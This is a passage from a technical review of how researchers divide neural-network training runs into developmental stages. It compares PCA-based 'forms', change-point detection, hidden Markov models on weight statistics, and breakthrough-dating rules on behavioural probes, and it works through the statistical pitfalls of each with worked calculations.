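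The idea behind forms is that a network may move toward a partial solution that is easy to reach, such as a rule of thumb that works for some of its inputs. Once the network has learned what it can from the rule of thumb, its distance from the partial solution levels off, but the loss keeps falling because the network is still improving on everything else. This levelling off could mark a stage boundary in a run like the language run, whose loss has no clear plateaus.

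Finding forms took visual judgement, unlike applying the LLC rule. The group plotted the osculating circles and looked for places where many nearly coincided, and for cusps, where the curve's direction seemed to change abruptly.

Two forms were found in the language run and four in the regression run. Each form's range of influence in the table is the period when the curve roughly circles that form.

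| Run | Form (step) | Range of influence (steps) | LLC boundary it is meant to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 6,500–10,000 | 6,500 |
| Language | 17,700 | 17,500–25,000 | 17,000 |
| Regression | 2,500 | 1,800–2,600 | 1,000 |
| Regression | 34,500 | 30,000–40,000 | 40,000 |
| Regression | 106,100 | 90,000–125,000 | 126,000 |
| Regression | 168,900 | 150,000–190,000 | None |

Hoogland and colleagues used forms to corroborate LLC boundaries, not to count stages. If each form were a boundary, the language run would have three stages instead of five. The regression run would still have five, but it would gain a boundary at the form at step 168,900 and lose the LLC boundary at step 320,000, which has no accompanying form. They suggest that the form at step 168,900 marks a substage, because the LLC curve also slows at about step 220,000, though not enough to meet the original tolerance.

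Some of the matches are loose. The first regression form appears two and a half times as late as the boundary it is paired with, and its range of influence begins only at step 1,800. The counts also cover only part of training, because the group did not analyse the final stage of either run apart from the form at step 17,700, which falls just after the last LLC boundary. The final stage takes up about two thirds of the language run and more than a third of the regression run.

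A form is a list of outputs, so inspecting its content can provide evidence too. The first language form has high values where the next token begins a new word. However, its coordinates are 99, −5 and 14, so it lies almost exactly along component 1, and the pattern mostly describes that component. The second form, with coordinates −21, 33 and 30, has extreme values on repeated sequences of the kind that an induction circuit continues, and it appears just after the stage in which the induction heads develop. Component 2 alone doesn't show the same pattern, so the second form is better evidence that a form can correspond to something the network learned.

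### Random walks also turn

The main objection is that PCA produces smooth curves with regular turns even from pure noise. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analyzed the path of a point that takes n random steps in a space with many more than n dimensions.

In such a space, two independent random steps are almost exactly at right angles. If every step has length 1, the inner product of the positions at times s and t is simply the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. Almost no randomness is left in the table of these inner products, and PCA depends only on this table. Its inverse acts like a second derivative with the sign reversed. The functions whose second derivative is a multiple of themselves are sines and cosines, and after the average position has been subtracted, the cosines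 remain. The score on component k at time t is

√(2n) / (πk) · cos(πkt/n).

Component 1 sweeps once from one side to the other. Component 2 goes out and back with half the amplitude of component 1, component 3 makes three sweeps with a third of that amplitude, and so on. Plotting these scores against each other gives Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two oscillations at right angles produce. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the result closely matched the formula.

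The first two components make the problem plain. In units where component 1 has amplitude 1, they satisfy

x₂ = x₁² − ½.

This is the parabola from the earlier example turned upside down, with a vertex exactly halfway through the walk, although nothing happened there.

The formula also gives each component's share of the variance in a random walk, 6/(π²k²), or 61, 15 and 7 percent for the first three. The language run's shares are similar, at 56, 15 and 7 percent, so finding most of the variance in a few components is not a sign of real structure. The similarity doesn't show that the run is a random walk, because other smooth paths can have similar shares. In the regression run, component 2's share is only about half the random-walk value.

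Ordinary training differs from a free random walk because gradients pull the network towards lower loss, but the cosines also appear in more realistic walks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein obtained them for a walk with momentum, and for one in which every step also includes a pull towards a minimum. If the walk drifts steadily in one direction, component 1 captures the drift and the other components behave as before. They also compared the variances with those of a linear image classifier and a large image network, ResNet-50, and found that both resembled a random walk with drift. But those comparisons used the networks' parameters, not their outputs.

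Hoogland and colleagues accept the point and call Lissajous curves the null hypothesis. They compared their scores over time with a simulated walk and found that many of the scores looked like cosines only in certain parts of training.

Researchers can also check a turn by leaving out later checkpoints. A turn caused by a change in the network should stay near the same step, whereas the walk's vertex is at t = n/2 and so depends on where the walk ends. In a walk of 50,000 steps, the vertex is at step 25,000, but analysing only the first 20,000 steps moves it to step 10,000.

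### Whether agreement between the plots is enough

Hoogland and colleagues' main defence is that a form requires all three plots to agree. The midpoint of the random walk nearly passes. The plots of 1 against 2 and 2 against 3 both have a vertex there, and both put its centre at zero on every coordinate. But the plot of 1 against 3 follows

x₃ = −x₁ + (4/3)x₁³,

which is straight at that point, as it passes from bending one way to bending the other. Its osculating circle has infinite radius and no centre that could match. Requiring agreement in all three plots therefore rules out the most conspicuous false turn.

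Applied exactly, though, the requirement rules out nearly everything else as well. Write d₁, d₂ and d₃ for the differences between the curve's coordinates and the centre's. A vertex in the plot of 1 against 2 means that the first three derivatives of d₁² + d₂² are zero, and likewise for the other pairs. Adding the sums for the two pairs that contain d₁, subtracting the third and halving leaves d₁² alone, so its first three derivatives must be zero too. The first two give

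d₁d₁′ = 0 and (d₁′)² + d₁d₁″ = 0.

The first equation makes d₁′ zero if d₁ isn't zero, and the second makes it zero if d₁ is zero. The same holds for d₂ and d₃, so the curve must be stationary in all three components at once. A random walk's curve is stationary only at its two ends. But Hoogland and colleagues report that the transformers' curves don't stop either, although some of the two-dimensional projections have cusps.

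The published forms can therefore satisfy the requirement only approximately. The group derived these equations and checked the first, which requires each score either to be at a turning point of its own or to equal the form's coordinate. Six scores were not near a turning point. In the language run, their values were 109, −31 and 33, compared with coordinates of 99, −21 and 33. In the regression run, they were 45, 64 and 68, compared with 45, 61 and 63. These are fairly close, but all six scores were still changing, so none can satisfy both equations. The first regression form can't be checked because the paper gives no coordinates for it.

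The appendix gives a looser definition, which requires only that the first three derivatives of d₁² + d₂² + d₃² be zero. This is the three-dimensional version of a vertex, with a sphere in place of the circle. The condition gives three linear equations for the three coordinates of the centre, which have a solution at almost every point of a smooth curve in three dimensions. Under this definition, almost every training step would be a form, as would almost every step of a random walk.

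For the same reason, a flat-bottomed distance curve is weak evidence. The group plotted the squared distance from the network to each form except the first regression form, and took the flat bottoms of the curves as confirmation. A random walk also produces flat-bottomed curves. For example, its squared distance from the point (1, −0.75, 0.42), measured in the first three components, reaches a minimum a third of the way through the walk, and the first three derivatives are zero there.

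The group used a standard between the two definitions: several plots that turn visibly at about the same time, with centres that roughly agree. This is less likely to happen by chance than a single turn, but how much less likely depends on how much disagreement one accepts. One could estimate the difference by searching for forms in many simulated walks, with the same smoothing and standards, and counting how many are found.

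The next version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), divides the same two runs by the LLC alone, and its summary of the methodology doesn't include essential dynamics. It cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's paper as a reason for caution about studying loss landscapes with methods that reduce the number of dimensions.

### Comparing many runs in the same space

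*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* also uses PCA of outputs, but to compare runs. It trains 24 transformers on the regression problem for 150,000 steps each. All of them start from the same parameters, but the number of linear rules they are trained on ranges from one to unlimited.

A transformer trained on few rules can memorize them and work out which one applies to each new sequence. With more rules, ridge regression may work better. This is a standard method for fitting a linear rule to noisy examples, and it also works for rules that were not in the training data. The question was which of these solutions each transformer approached, and when.

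Every checkpoint of every transformer made predictions on the same 512 sequences, all generated by a rule common to the 24 training sets. Each sequence requires 16 predictions, so each checkpoint is represented by a list of 8,192 numbers. A single PCA of all these lists put the 24 curves in the same space. The two ideal solutions also make predictions on these sequences, so they appear in that space as fixed points, although they were not used to compute the components.

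Transformers trained on very few rules went straight to the memorizing solution. Those trained on 362 or more went to ridge regression and stayed there. With 16 to 128 rules, the curves first bent towards ridge regression and then turned towards memorization. The error on new rules reached its minimum at about the time of the turn, at step 2,570 with 16 rules and step 14,700 with 128. If that turn counts as a boundary between stages, these runs have two stages, and runs that go directly to either solution have one.

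The two plotted components explain only 27.5 percent of the variance, and the paper repeats the warning about Lissajous curves. It treats the turns as meaningful only because the separately measured error on new rules also changes direction. Comparing runs also supports this reading. The random-walk formula gives every run of the same length the same turning point, so it doesn't explain why the turn comes later with more rules or disappears with enough of them.

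The main analysis combined evenly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints. Using only the logarithmically spaced ones gave similar results, but using only the evenly spaced ones changed the curves so much that different patterns of variation seemed to dominate. Choosing different checkpoints changes the components, and therefore the plots in which a researcher looks for turns.

### A single early turning point

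Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, also look for a change of direction, but in the parameters. They trained the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. For pairs of training steps, they computed one minus the cosine of the angle between the two parameter vectors, which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. In VGG-16, this value was highest when the later step was 2,500, whichever earlier step they compared it with. They call such a step an inflection point, and it divides training into two phases.

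To test whether the phases differ, they then trained two copies of a network from the same starting parameters and with the same random noise, but changed one copy's parameters by about 10⁻⁷ at a chosen step. If they made the change before the inflection point, the copies later gave different answers on many test images, and the loss rose along the straight line between their parameters, which suggests that the copies had settled in separate valleys of the loss. A change after the inflection point had far less effect.

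This evidence doesn't depend on PCA and is hard to explain with a random walk, because two free random walks that start 10⁻⁷ apart and take identical steps stay exactly 10⁻⁷ apart.

Another measurement used the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel changed a great deal early in training, then continued to change, but only within a narrow range of directions. In ResNet-20, both this shift and the inflection point came between steps 100 and 500, so the boundary is much less precise than the single figure for VGG-16 suggests.

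Zhou and colleagues find two phases partly because of how they search for them. They look for the single step where the difference in direction is largest, so their search can't divide a run into more than two phases, however many smaller turns it contains. The experiment with perturbed copies supports a real difference between early and late training, but it doesn't establish that training is uniform within each phase.

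## Change-points and hidden states fitted to training metrics

Unlike Zhou and colleagues' search, change-point detection can return any number of boundaries, including none. It divides a finished series of measurements into segments, fits a simple model to each, and adds a boundary only where doing so improves the fit by more than a fixed amount.

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe the usual procedure, which looks for the segmentation with the lowest value of

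(total misfit)/σ² + β × (number of change-points).

In the simplest version, each segment has a constant level, and the misfit is the sum of squared differences between the measurements and their segment's mean. The measurement noise has variance σ², and each change-point adds a penalty β. Without the penalty, the best segmentation would put every checkpoint in its own segment, with zero misfit. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) calls β a smoothing parameter because a high penalty removes short segments, much as heavy smoothing removes short pauses.

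A series of 200 checkpoints has 199 places for a boundary, so it has 2¹⁹⁹ possible segmentations. A program can find the best one by working forwards. For each checkpoint s, it tries every earlier checkpoint t as the last boundary, and adds the cost of the segment from t to s to the best cost already found for everything up to t. This takes about 20,000 comparisons. Killick and colleagues' algorithm, PELT, gives the same answer faster by dropping candidates for t that can no longer be the best. Binary segmentation, an older method, splits the series at the best single point, then splits each part, and stops when no split lowers the cost. It can miss the best segmentation, so it may report a different number of stages from PELT even with the same penalty.

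### When a real step produces a boundary

Suppose that a metric has one level for m checkpoints and then jumps by d to a new level for another m. A single segment puts its mean halfway between the levels, so each of the 2m checkpoints is off by d/2, and the misfit from the jump is 2m × d²/4 = md²/2. Two segments remove this misfit. Apart from the effects of noise, the method keeps the boundary if

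md²/2 > βσ².

Common choices of β come from information criteria, which add a penalty for each parameter in a model. Akaike's criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds ln n, where n is the number of observations. Each change-point has two parameters, its position and a new level, so its BIC penalty is 2 ln n, or 10.6 for 200 checkpoints. *Penalty Learning for Changepoint Detection via Automatic Feature Extraction using RNN* (Nguyen and Hocking, 2025) gives the BIC penalty as σ² ln n in the units of the misfit, which is half as much. Researchers who report only that they used BIC have therefore not fully specified the penalty.

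With a penalty of 10.6σ², a jump must exceed 1.46σ to be detected between two stretches of 10 checkpoints, but only 0.46σ between two stretches of 100. Saving checkpoints more often therefore makes smaller jumps detectable in the same run. For example, if a run has 20 checkpoints and a jump of 1σ in the middle, splitting it at the jump reduces the squared error by 5σ². This is less than the penalty of 6.0σ² for 20 checkpoints, so the method finds one stage. With 200 checkpoints over the same period, the split reduces the squared error by 50σ² against a penalty of 10.6σ², so the method finds two. Killick and colleagues point out that one would naturally expect more change-points in a longer series, but not necessarily in one that samples the same period more often.

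This calculation assumes that the noise is independent across checkpoints. If 20 independent measurements contain no step, splitting them at a given place still reduces the misfit by σ² on average, because two means fit the noise slightly better than one. If each measurement becomes ten checkpoints with identical noise, every misfit is ten times larger. The same split then reduces the misfit by 10σ² on average, nearly as much as the penalty of 10.6σ² for 200 checkpoints. With 19 such places to try, the method will very probably find at least one false boundary.

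Training metrics are likely to have correlated noise, since neighbouring checkpoints have similar parameters and researchers often test them on the same data. For the LLC estimates in the regression run, Hoogland and colleagues also reused the same random numbers at every checkpoint. Fearnhead and Grose (2022), in *cpop*, advise a larger penalty when noise is positively correlated. Correlation can also bias the estimate of σ². If the noise at neighbouring checkpoints has a correlation of 0.9 and a researcher estimates σ² from the differences between them, the estimate is a tenth of the true value, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten.

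### A steady rise with no stages

A constant-level model also finds boundaries in a metric that changes at a perfectly steady rate. Let the metric rise by H over N checkpoints, and divide the rise into K equal segments. Within a segment the metric rises by H/K, and its average squared distance from the segment's mean is (H/K)²/12. The total cost, in units of the misfit, is

NH²/(12K²) + βσ²(K − 1).

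More segments reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest at about

K = (NH²/(6βσ²))^(1/3).

For 200 checkpoints, a rise of 10σ and a penalty of 10.6, this gives 6.8, and the best whole number is 7. Multiplying the penalty by five still gives 4. With 2,000 checkpoints, independent noise and the corresponding BIC penalty of 15.2, the best number is 13. None of these boundaries marks a change in how the metric behaves.

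In stage LR2 of the regression run, the LLC rises by 149, about 35 times the average standard deviation of its estimates. If the logarithmically spaced checkpoints start at step 1, about 33 of them fall within this stage. If the LLC also rises steadily from one checkpoint to the next and the noise is independent, a rough calculation with the formula gives about nine segments, whereas Hoogland and colleagues' plateau rule gives a single stage.

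The same thing happens with real data. *Detecting changes in slope with an L₀ penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) discusses measurements of a bacterium that alternately rotates and stands still. An earlier analysis had fitted constant levels to its angular position and so divided periods of steady rotation into several short periods of rest. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2014) analyses readings from a probe lowered through layers of rock. The readings drift slowly between abrupt changes, and a BIC penalty divided them into 218 segments. After comparing several penalties, the researchers chose 12 segments as the most sensible number. In their simulations with drifting levels, all the standard penalties were far too small and produced many false change-points.

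### Straight lines instead of constant levels

Maidstone and colleagues solve this by fitting straight lines that meet at the change-points, so that a boundary marks a change in slope. A single line fits the steady rise exactly, and a second line could only follow the noise, so the seven segments become one. They also found statistical evidence that joined lines describe the bacterium's movement better than constant levels.

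Subtracting each measurement from the next and looking for changes in the level of the differences loses most of the information. In the example with 200 checkpoints, the metric rises by 0.05σ per checkpoint, while the noise in each difference has a standard deviation of 1.4σ. Binary segmentation doesn't work for slopes either, because its first cut tends to fall midway between two real changes. Maidstone and colleagues' program, CPOP, fits all the changes together. Since neighbouring lines share an endpoint, it has to track the best score for every possible height of the line at a boundary, as well as for every position of the boundary.

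The form of the penalty also affects the number of change-points found. A related method, trend filtering, penalizes the total amount by which the slope changes rather than the number of changes. Two changes of 0.5 then receive the same penalty as one change of 1, so the method can replace a single sharp bend with several small ones. Fearnhead and Grose show that this can produce too many change-points, and that raising the penalty until the number is correct flattens the fitted curve.

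Their version of CPOP suits training runs because it accepts unevenly spaced measurements and can give less weight to noisier ones, such as LLC estimates from late in training. Users can also set a minimum segment length, which excludes shorter stages regardless of the data.

Fitting straight lines also produces false boundaries when a metric follows a smooth curve. Suppose the metric again rises by 10σ over 200 checkpoints, but starts fast and slows at a constant rate until it stops. One line leaves a misfit of 111σ² beyond the noise, while two lines that meet halfway leave 7σ². The saving of 104σ² is much larger than the penalty of 10.6σ², so the method reports two stages even though the rate of slowing never changes. With 2,000 checkpoints and independent noise, it reports three. Many training curves slow down in this way, so a change in slope is also weak evidence of a boundary unless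 a smooth curve fits clearly worse.

### Trying a range of penalties

Researchers can find out how the number of segments depends on the penalty instead of choosing one value. Haynes and colleagues' algorithm, CROPS, does this without testing every value. For each number of change-points, the total to be minimized is the lowest achievable misfit plus the penalty multiplied by that number. This total rises linearly with the penalty, and faster when there are more change-points, so the best number of change-points can only stay the same or fall as the penalty rises. CROPS runs the search at both ends of a penalty range, then at the penalty where the two solutions have equal totals, and continues in this way until it has found every change in the best number within the range.

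The next table compares the steady rise with a staircase of four levels of equal length. Both cover 200 checkpoints and rise by 10σ in total. Each jump in the staircase is 3.33σ, with 50 checkpoints on either side, so by the rule for a step, removing a boundary adds 50 × (3.33σ)²/2 = 278σ² to the misfit.

| Best number of segments | Penalties for the steady rise | Penalties for the staircase |
|---|---|---|
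| 7 | 8–12 | None |
| 6 | 12–20 | None |
| 5 | 20–38 | None |
| 4 | 38–81 | About 10–278 |
| 3 | 81–231 | None |
| 2 | 231–1,250 | 278–2,222 |
| 1 | Above 1,250 | Above 2,222 |

The staircase has four segments over a 27-fold range of penalties. Below a penalty of about 10, noise starts to create extra segments. For the steady rise, the number of segments changes at almost every increase in the penalty, which suggests that the boundaries aren't real. However, getting the same number over a wide range of penalties doesn't prove that there are stages, because the steady rise also has two segments over a more than fivefold range. Some numbers may not appear at any penalty. The staircase never has three segments, and in an example from Haynes and colleagues, the best number of change-points ranges from 7 to 16 but is never 9, 11, 12, 14 or 15.

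Nguyen and Hocking instead learn the penalty from examples. Experts mark regions of a series and give the number of changes they expect in each, usually zero or one. A neural network learns to predict a penalty that reproduces these labels. To use this method on training runs, researchers would first have to agree on which parts of a curve contain a boundary, so the number of stages would depend on their judgement.

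### Hidden Markov models

A change-point method fits each segment separately, so it can't show that a late segment resembles an early one, but a hidden Markov model can assign both to the same state. It assumes that the network is in one of several states at each checkpoint, that measurements in each state vary around that state's mean, and that the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The fitting program estimates the means, the variation around them and the transition probabilities, then assigns a state to every checkpoint.

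The transition probabilities act as a penalty on changes of state. If a state continues with probability 0.99 and changes to one particular other state with probability 0.01, a change lowers the log-likelihood by ln 99, or 4.6. Change-point costs use twice this scale, so the equivalent penalty is 9.2, not far from the 10.6 in the earlier examples. The difference is that the program estimates this penalty from the data. Researchers still have to choose the number of states, and often pick the one with the lowest

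BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and p is its number of parameters.

Hu and colleagues used this approach on four tasks, training 40 networks with different random seeds for each task. In modular addition, a small transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In sparse parities, the answer depends on only 3 of 40 input bits. Both tasks can produce grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. The other two tasks were image classification on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories). They also changed the architecture or training settings for two of the tasks to make training more or less stable.

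For each setup, they computed the fourteen weight statistics at every checkpoint, rescaled each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within a run, and fitted a single model to many runs. They chose the number of states by BIC on a held-out fifth of the runs. They also tried a hidden Markov model of just one statistic, the L₂ norm (a measure of overall weight size), and k-means clustering, which groups similar checkpoints without considering their order.

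| Task | States, 14 statistics | States, L₂ norm only | k-means clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Modular addition, stabilized | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Sparse parities | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilized | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| MNIST | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Each extra state adds far fewer parameters to the smaller model, which helps explain why one statistic gives more states than fourteen. If the model estimates all the correlations between the statistics, a sixth state adds 130 parameters with fourteen statistics and 13 with one. The larger model's fit must therefore improve ten times as much for a sixth state to lower the BIC. K-means has no penalty for moving back and forth between clusters, and in five of the six setups it used all 16 clusters that Hu and colleagues allowed.

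They prefer the smaller numbers because each state is easier to interpret when there are fewer. That is a good practical reason, but it isn't evidence that training on modular addition has 6 parts rather than 15.

### States and stages

A training run has one more stage than it has state changes. The number of stages can differ from the number of states in the model, because a run may skip some states and return to others.

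In modular addition, every run starts in state 1 and reaches low loss in state 3. Some runs go there directly, some go through state 2, and some go through state 5 and then state 2. Up to and including state 3, a run therefore has two, three or four stages, although the same six-state model describes all the runs. Of the three routes that Hu and colleagues illustrate, the direct one was the fastest and the one through states 5 and 2 was the slowest. The training loss falls almost to zero while the network is still in state 1, so the model has no boundary at memorization. A change-point method applied to the training loss would probably put one there.

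All 40 CIFAR-100 runs pass through the same five states in the same order, so each has five stages. Hu and colleagues then removed batch normalization and residual connections, two components that make deep networks easier to train. The fitted model still had five states, but the runs no longer followed the same path. They started in state 3, from which 29 runs moved to state 2 and 12 moved to state 1. These counts add up to 41 because a run can make both moves. A path that goes from state 3 to 1, back to 3, and then to 2 has four stages but only three distinct states, because it visits state 3 twice.

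Two states may also be alternatives, with each run passing through only one of them. In five training runs of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the path forks after state 2, with two runs going to state 0 and three to state 3. The average weight moves in opposite directions along the two branches but ends up at about the same value. The fork would not be visible in the loss, which falls at nearly the same rate in all five runs. Counting both branches as stages would give more stages than any single run has.

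Training settings can change the number of states even when the task stays the same. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalization to the modular addition network and reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 256, the network learned about 30 times faster. The model fitted to the training metrics then had three states instead of six, and all the runs followed the same path through them.

As evidence that the states matter, Hu and colleagues used linear regression to relate the time each run took to reach a chosen accuracy to the share of checkpoints it spent in each state. The regression explained 98 percent of the variance for modular addition and 96 percent for sparse parities, but only 9 percent for CIFAR-100 and 5 percent for MNIST. The high figures are weaker evidence than they look, because if a network must leave a state before it can reach the required accuracy, staying there longer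 delays it almost by definition. Hu and colleagues say they are describing a relationship, not forecasting from early checkpoints.

Slow drift is a problem for these models too, because each state has a constant mean. On CIFAR-100, the weight norms increase at every change of state, and the changes look much alike. The five states could be steps fitted to one smooth trend, like the seven segments in the steady rise. The one-statistic model and k-means do not test this possibility, because they cannot represent drift either. Hu and colleagues suggest trying an autoregressive hidden Markov model in future work, which would allow continuous change within a state. If such a model needed only one state for CIFAR-100, the case for five stages would be weak.

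### The same states under different data orders

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) used a hidden Markov model to test whether the order of the training data changes the stages. They trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens in random order and in three sorted orders. One sorted order started with text whose words people learn young, another with text that uses rarer words, and the third with text that uses few different verbs. They fitted a single hidden Markov model to runs of the 14-million-parameter network under all four orders, using the same fourteen statistics as Hu and colleagues.

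The main text gives five states, following the PolyPythias study of repeated Pythia runs. An appendix tests every number from 1 to 20, and both AIC and BIC select five. For any realistic number of checkpoints, BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC. The fifth state therefore improves the fit enough to outweigh BIC's larger penalty, while a sixth doesn't improve it enough to outweigh even AIC's smaller one. This agreement makes the result less sensitive to the choice of penalty, though both criteria assume constant means and independent noise within a state.

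Runs under all four orders shared the same states and transitions, but spent different amounts of time in the states. The network stayed longer in the second phase with the word-frequency order, and longer in the third with the other two sorted orders. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that sorting the data didn't create new stages, at least in a five-state model.

Fitting the runs together doesn't guarantee this result, since Hu and colleagues also did so and still found different paths for different seeds. But rescaling each run separately makes shared states more likely, because the model can then detect differences in the timing and shape of a change but not in its size. For example, if a norm doubles in one run and grows fivefold in another along a curve of the same shape, the two series are identical after rescaling.

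Networks can also pass through the same states and learn different things. On a grammar test with questions such as "what did she buy", the 14-million-parameter network scored 54.6 percent after training in the verb order and 42.4 percent after random order. On phrases such as "at most", it scored 35.5 percent after the word-frequency order and 61.9 percent after random order. Statistics of the weights alone did not separate these runs into different stages.

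## Behavioural probes and breakthroughs on subsets of the data

A behavioural probe is a test score computed from a model's outputs alone, such as the grammar scores of the Pythia runs. A probe's curve over training shows a gain in some ability, but to get stage boundaries from it, a researcher must first define the training step at which the gain counts as having occurred.

### Three ways to date a gain

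Three simple rules can be used to pick a point on the score curve. The threshold rule picks the first checkpoint whose score passes a fixed level. The half-gain rule picks the first checkpoint at which the score has made half its total gain. The acceleration rule picks the breakthrough, which is the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply.

Suppose that a test offers two answers to each question, so that guessing gives 50 percent, and that a model's score follows the logistic curve

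S(t) = 50 + 30 / (1 + e^(−(t − 10,000)/1,000)).

The score rises from 50 to 80 percent, and makes the middle four fifths of that gain between steps 7,800 and 12,200.

| Rule | Step |
|---|---|
| Greatest acceleration, Δ = 5,000 | 7,090 |
| Greatest acceleration, Δ close to zero | 8,680 |
| Threshold of 60 percent | 9,310 |
| Half of the final gain | 10,000 |
| Threshold of 75 percent | 11,610 |
| Threshold of 79 percent | 13,370 |
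| Threshold of 85 percent | Never |

The dates are up to 6,300 steps apart, which is longer than the main part of the rise. The acceleration rule gives two of these dates because it compares the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ. With a wide window, the difference is largest well before the midpoint, when almost none of the rise has happened and most is to come.

The date a threshold gives depends on the size of a gain as well as its timing. A second model that learned at the same moment but levelled off at 74 percent would never pass the 75 percent threshold. The half-gain rule avoids this, but the date it gives depends on when training ends. If training had stopped at step 10,000, with the score at 65 percent, the rule would have dated the event to step 8,900.

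### One date for every curve

With its terms collected, the breakthrough formula that Chen and colleagues and Kangaslahti and colleagues use picks the step t that maximizes

f(t + Δ) − 2f(t) + f(t − Δ).

A curve with three equal breakthroughs gets one date, and so does a straight line with a little noise.

Counting events therefore requires a minimum size that noise alone rarely reaches. A researcher could then count every separate peak of the expression above that minimum. If each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the variance of the expression is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and its standard deviation is 2.4 points. Over 200 checkpoints, the largest value from noise alone is typically between 6 and 7 points, so a minimum of 8 would be reasonable.

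The size of a real event also depends on Δ. For the logistic curve, the expression peaks at 24 points with Δ = 5,000 but at 2.7 points with Δ = 1,000. The same minimum therefore gives one event with the wide window and none with the narrow one.

The formula finds the end of a drop instead of the start when it is applied directly to a loss, which falls as a model learns. This happens because the expression is positive both where a rising curve speeds up and where a falling curve levels off. For a falling version of the logistic curve and a small Δ, the formula gives step 11,320 instead of step 8,680. Reversing the sign of the loss first solves the problem.

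### Two breakthroughs inside one drop in the loss

In Chen and colleagues' study of BERT, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, which looks like a single event on the loss curve. The drop came at a consistent time in all three copies the group trained with different random seeds.

They then applied the formula to two other curves. One shows how accurately the best attention head for each grammatical relation picks out the related word. The other shows the score on BLiMP, a grammar test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT doesn't assign a probability to a whole sentence, so they masked each token in turn and added up the log-probabilities of the original tokens. The model gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the higher total.

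The attention score jumps during the first part of the drop in the loss and then levels off. The BLiMP score rises sharply during the second part, while the loss keeps falling. The researchers call the times of these two breakthroughs the structure onset and the capabilities onset. If each breakthrough marks a boundary between stages, the loss curve alone gives two stages, and the attention and BLiMP curves together give three.

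Using those two curves is also a choice. On most of the 67 BLiMP sets, accuracy clearly improves at the capabilities onset, but on some it falls at the structure onset. Dating the changes in each set separately could therefore produce more events.

The timing alone is also weak evidence that the attention pattern matters for grammar. Across 25 public BERT models trained with different seeds, the attention score had no significant correlation with the BLiMP score. The suppression experiment, which penalized attention between related words, is better evidence. After 100,000 steps, the average BLiMP score was 67 percent with the penalty and 74 percent without it.

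The loss in these penalized runs broke much earlier, at about step 6,000, and then declined smoothly. Over the same period, the group tested how well the model filled in a masked word from text fragments of various lengths. Performance rose abruptly first on the longest fragments and then on progressively shorter ones, so the model made a series of breakthroughs that did not show in the loss curve. In the ordinary runs, performance on all lengths rose abruptly at the same time. But the checkpoints were further apart by that point in training, so the group could not rule out a similar series there.

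An experiment on timing is evidence that the early break is real. The researchers removed the penalty at different steps and compared the models at step 100,000. Removing it after 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, 1.75 instead of 1.77. Removing it during the break gave the worst model on every measure. If the break came only from the choice of metric, it would not make the network unusually sensitive to a change in training at that moment.

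### Scores that sharpen a gradual gain

Some breakthroughs come from the metric. Suppose that the probability of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 over a period of training, and that an answer counts only if all 50 of its tokens are right. If errors are independent, the score is the token probability to the power of 50. The score stays below 10 percent for the first 91 percent of the period, then climbs from 10 to 90 percent in less than a tenth of it, even though the token probability rises at the same rate throughout.

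Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the sudden abilities reported in large language models have this cause. When they used continuous measures instead, most of the jumps became smooth curves, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*.

BLiMP accuracy has the same weakness, because a pair switches from wrong to right as soon as the grammatical sentence becomes more probable than the other. Chen and colleagues checked this by replacing accuracy with the grammatical sentence's share of the pair's combined probability, and the attention score with the average attention on related words. Both breaks remained clear.

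*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* uses continuous statistics for the same reason. A model with 3.6 million parameters was trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, with five random seeds. At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters, and a word counted as correct if it occurred in the training text. The average length of the correct words rose along an S-curve from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the loss curve had no break.

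These statistics are less continuous than they seem. A three-letter word counts only if all three characters are right. The description of the settings also mentions always choosing the most likely character. If the text was generated that way, it changes only when one character's probability overtakes another's, so gradual changes in probability can change the text abruptly.

Another problem is the study's main statistic, which is the variance of the number of correct words per 21-word window, divided by the mean. The study interprets a ratio of 1 as randomness and a lower ratio as regular, structured use. But if each word is independently correct with probability p, the mean is 21p and the variance is 21p(1 − p), so the ratio is 1 − p, which is below 1 even though the correct words are random. For incorrect words, the ratio is p.

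If the share of correct words grows from 10 to 80 percent, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The study reports a swap in this direction as the signature of its transition, but a growing share of correct words is enough to produce the swap, even if how regularly the words occur doesn't change. There may still have been a transition, because the share itself may have changed quickly, but the ratios are not separate evidence for it.

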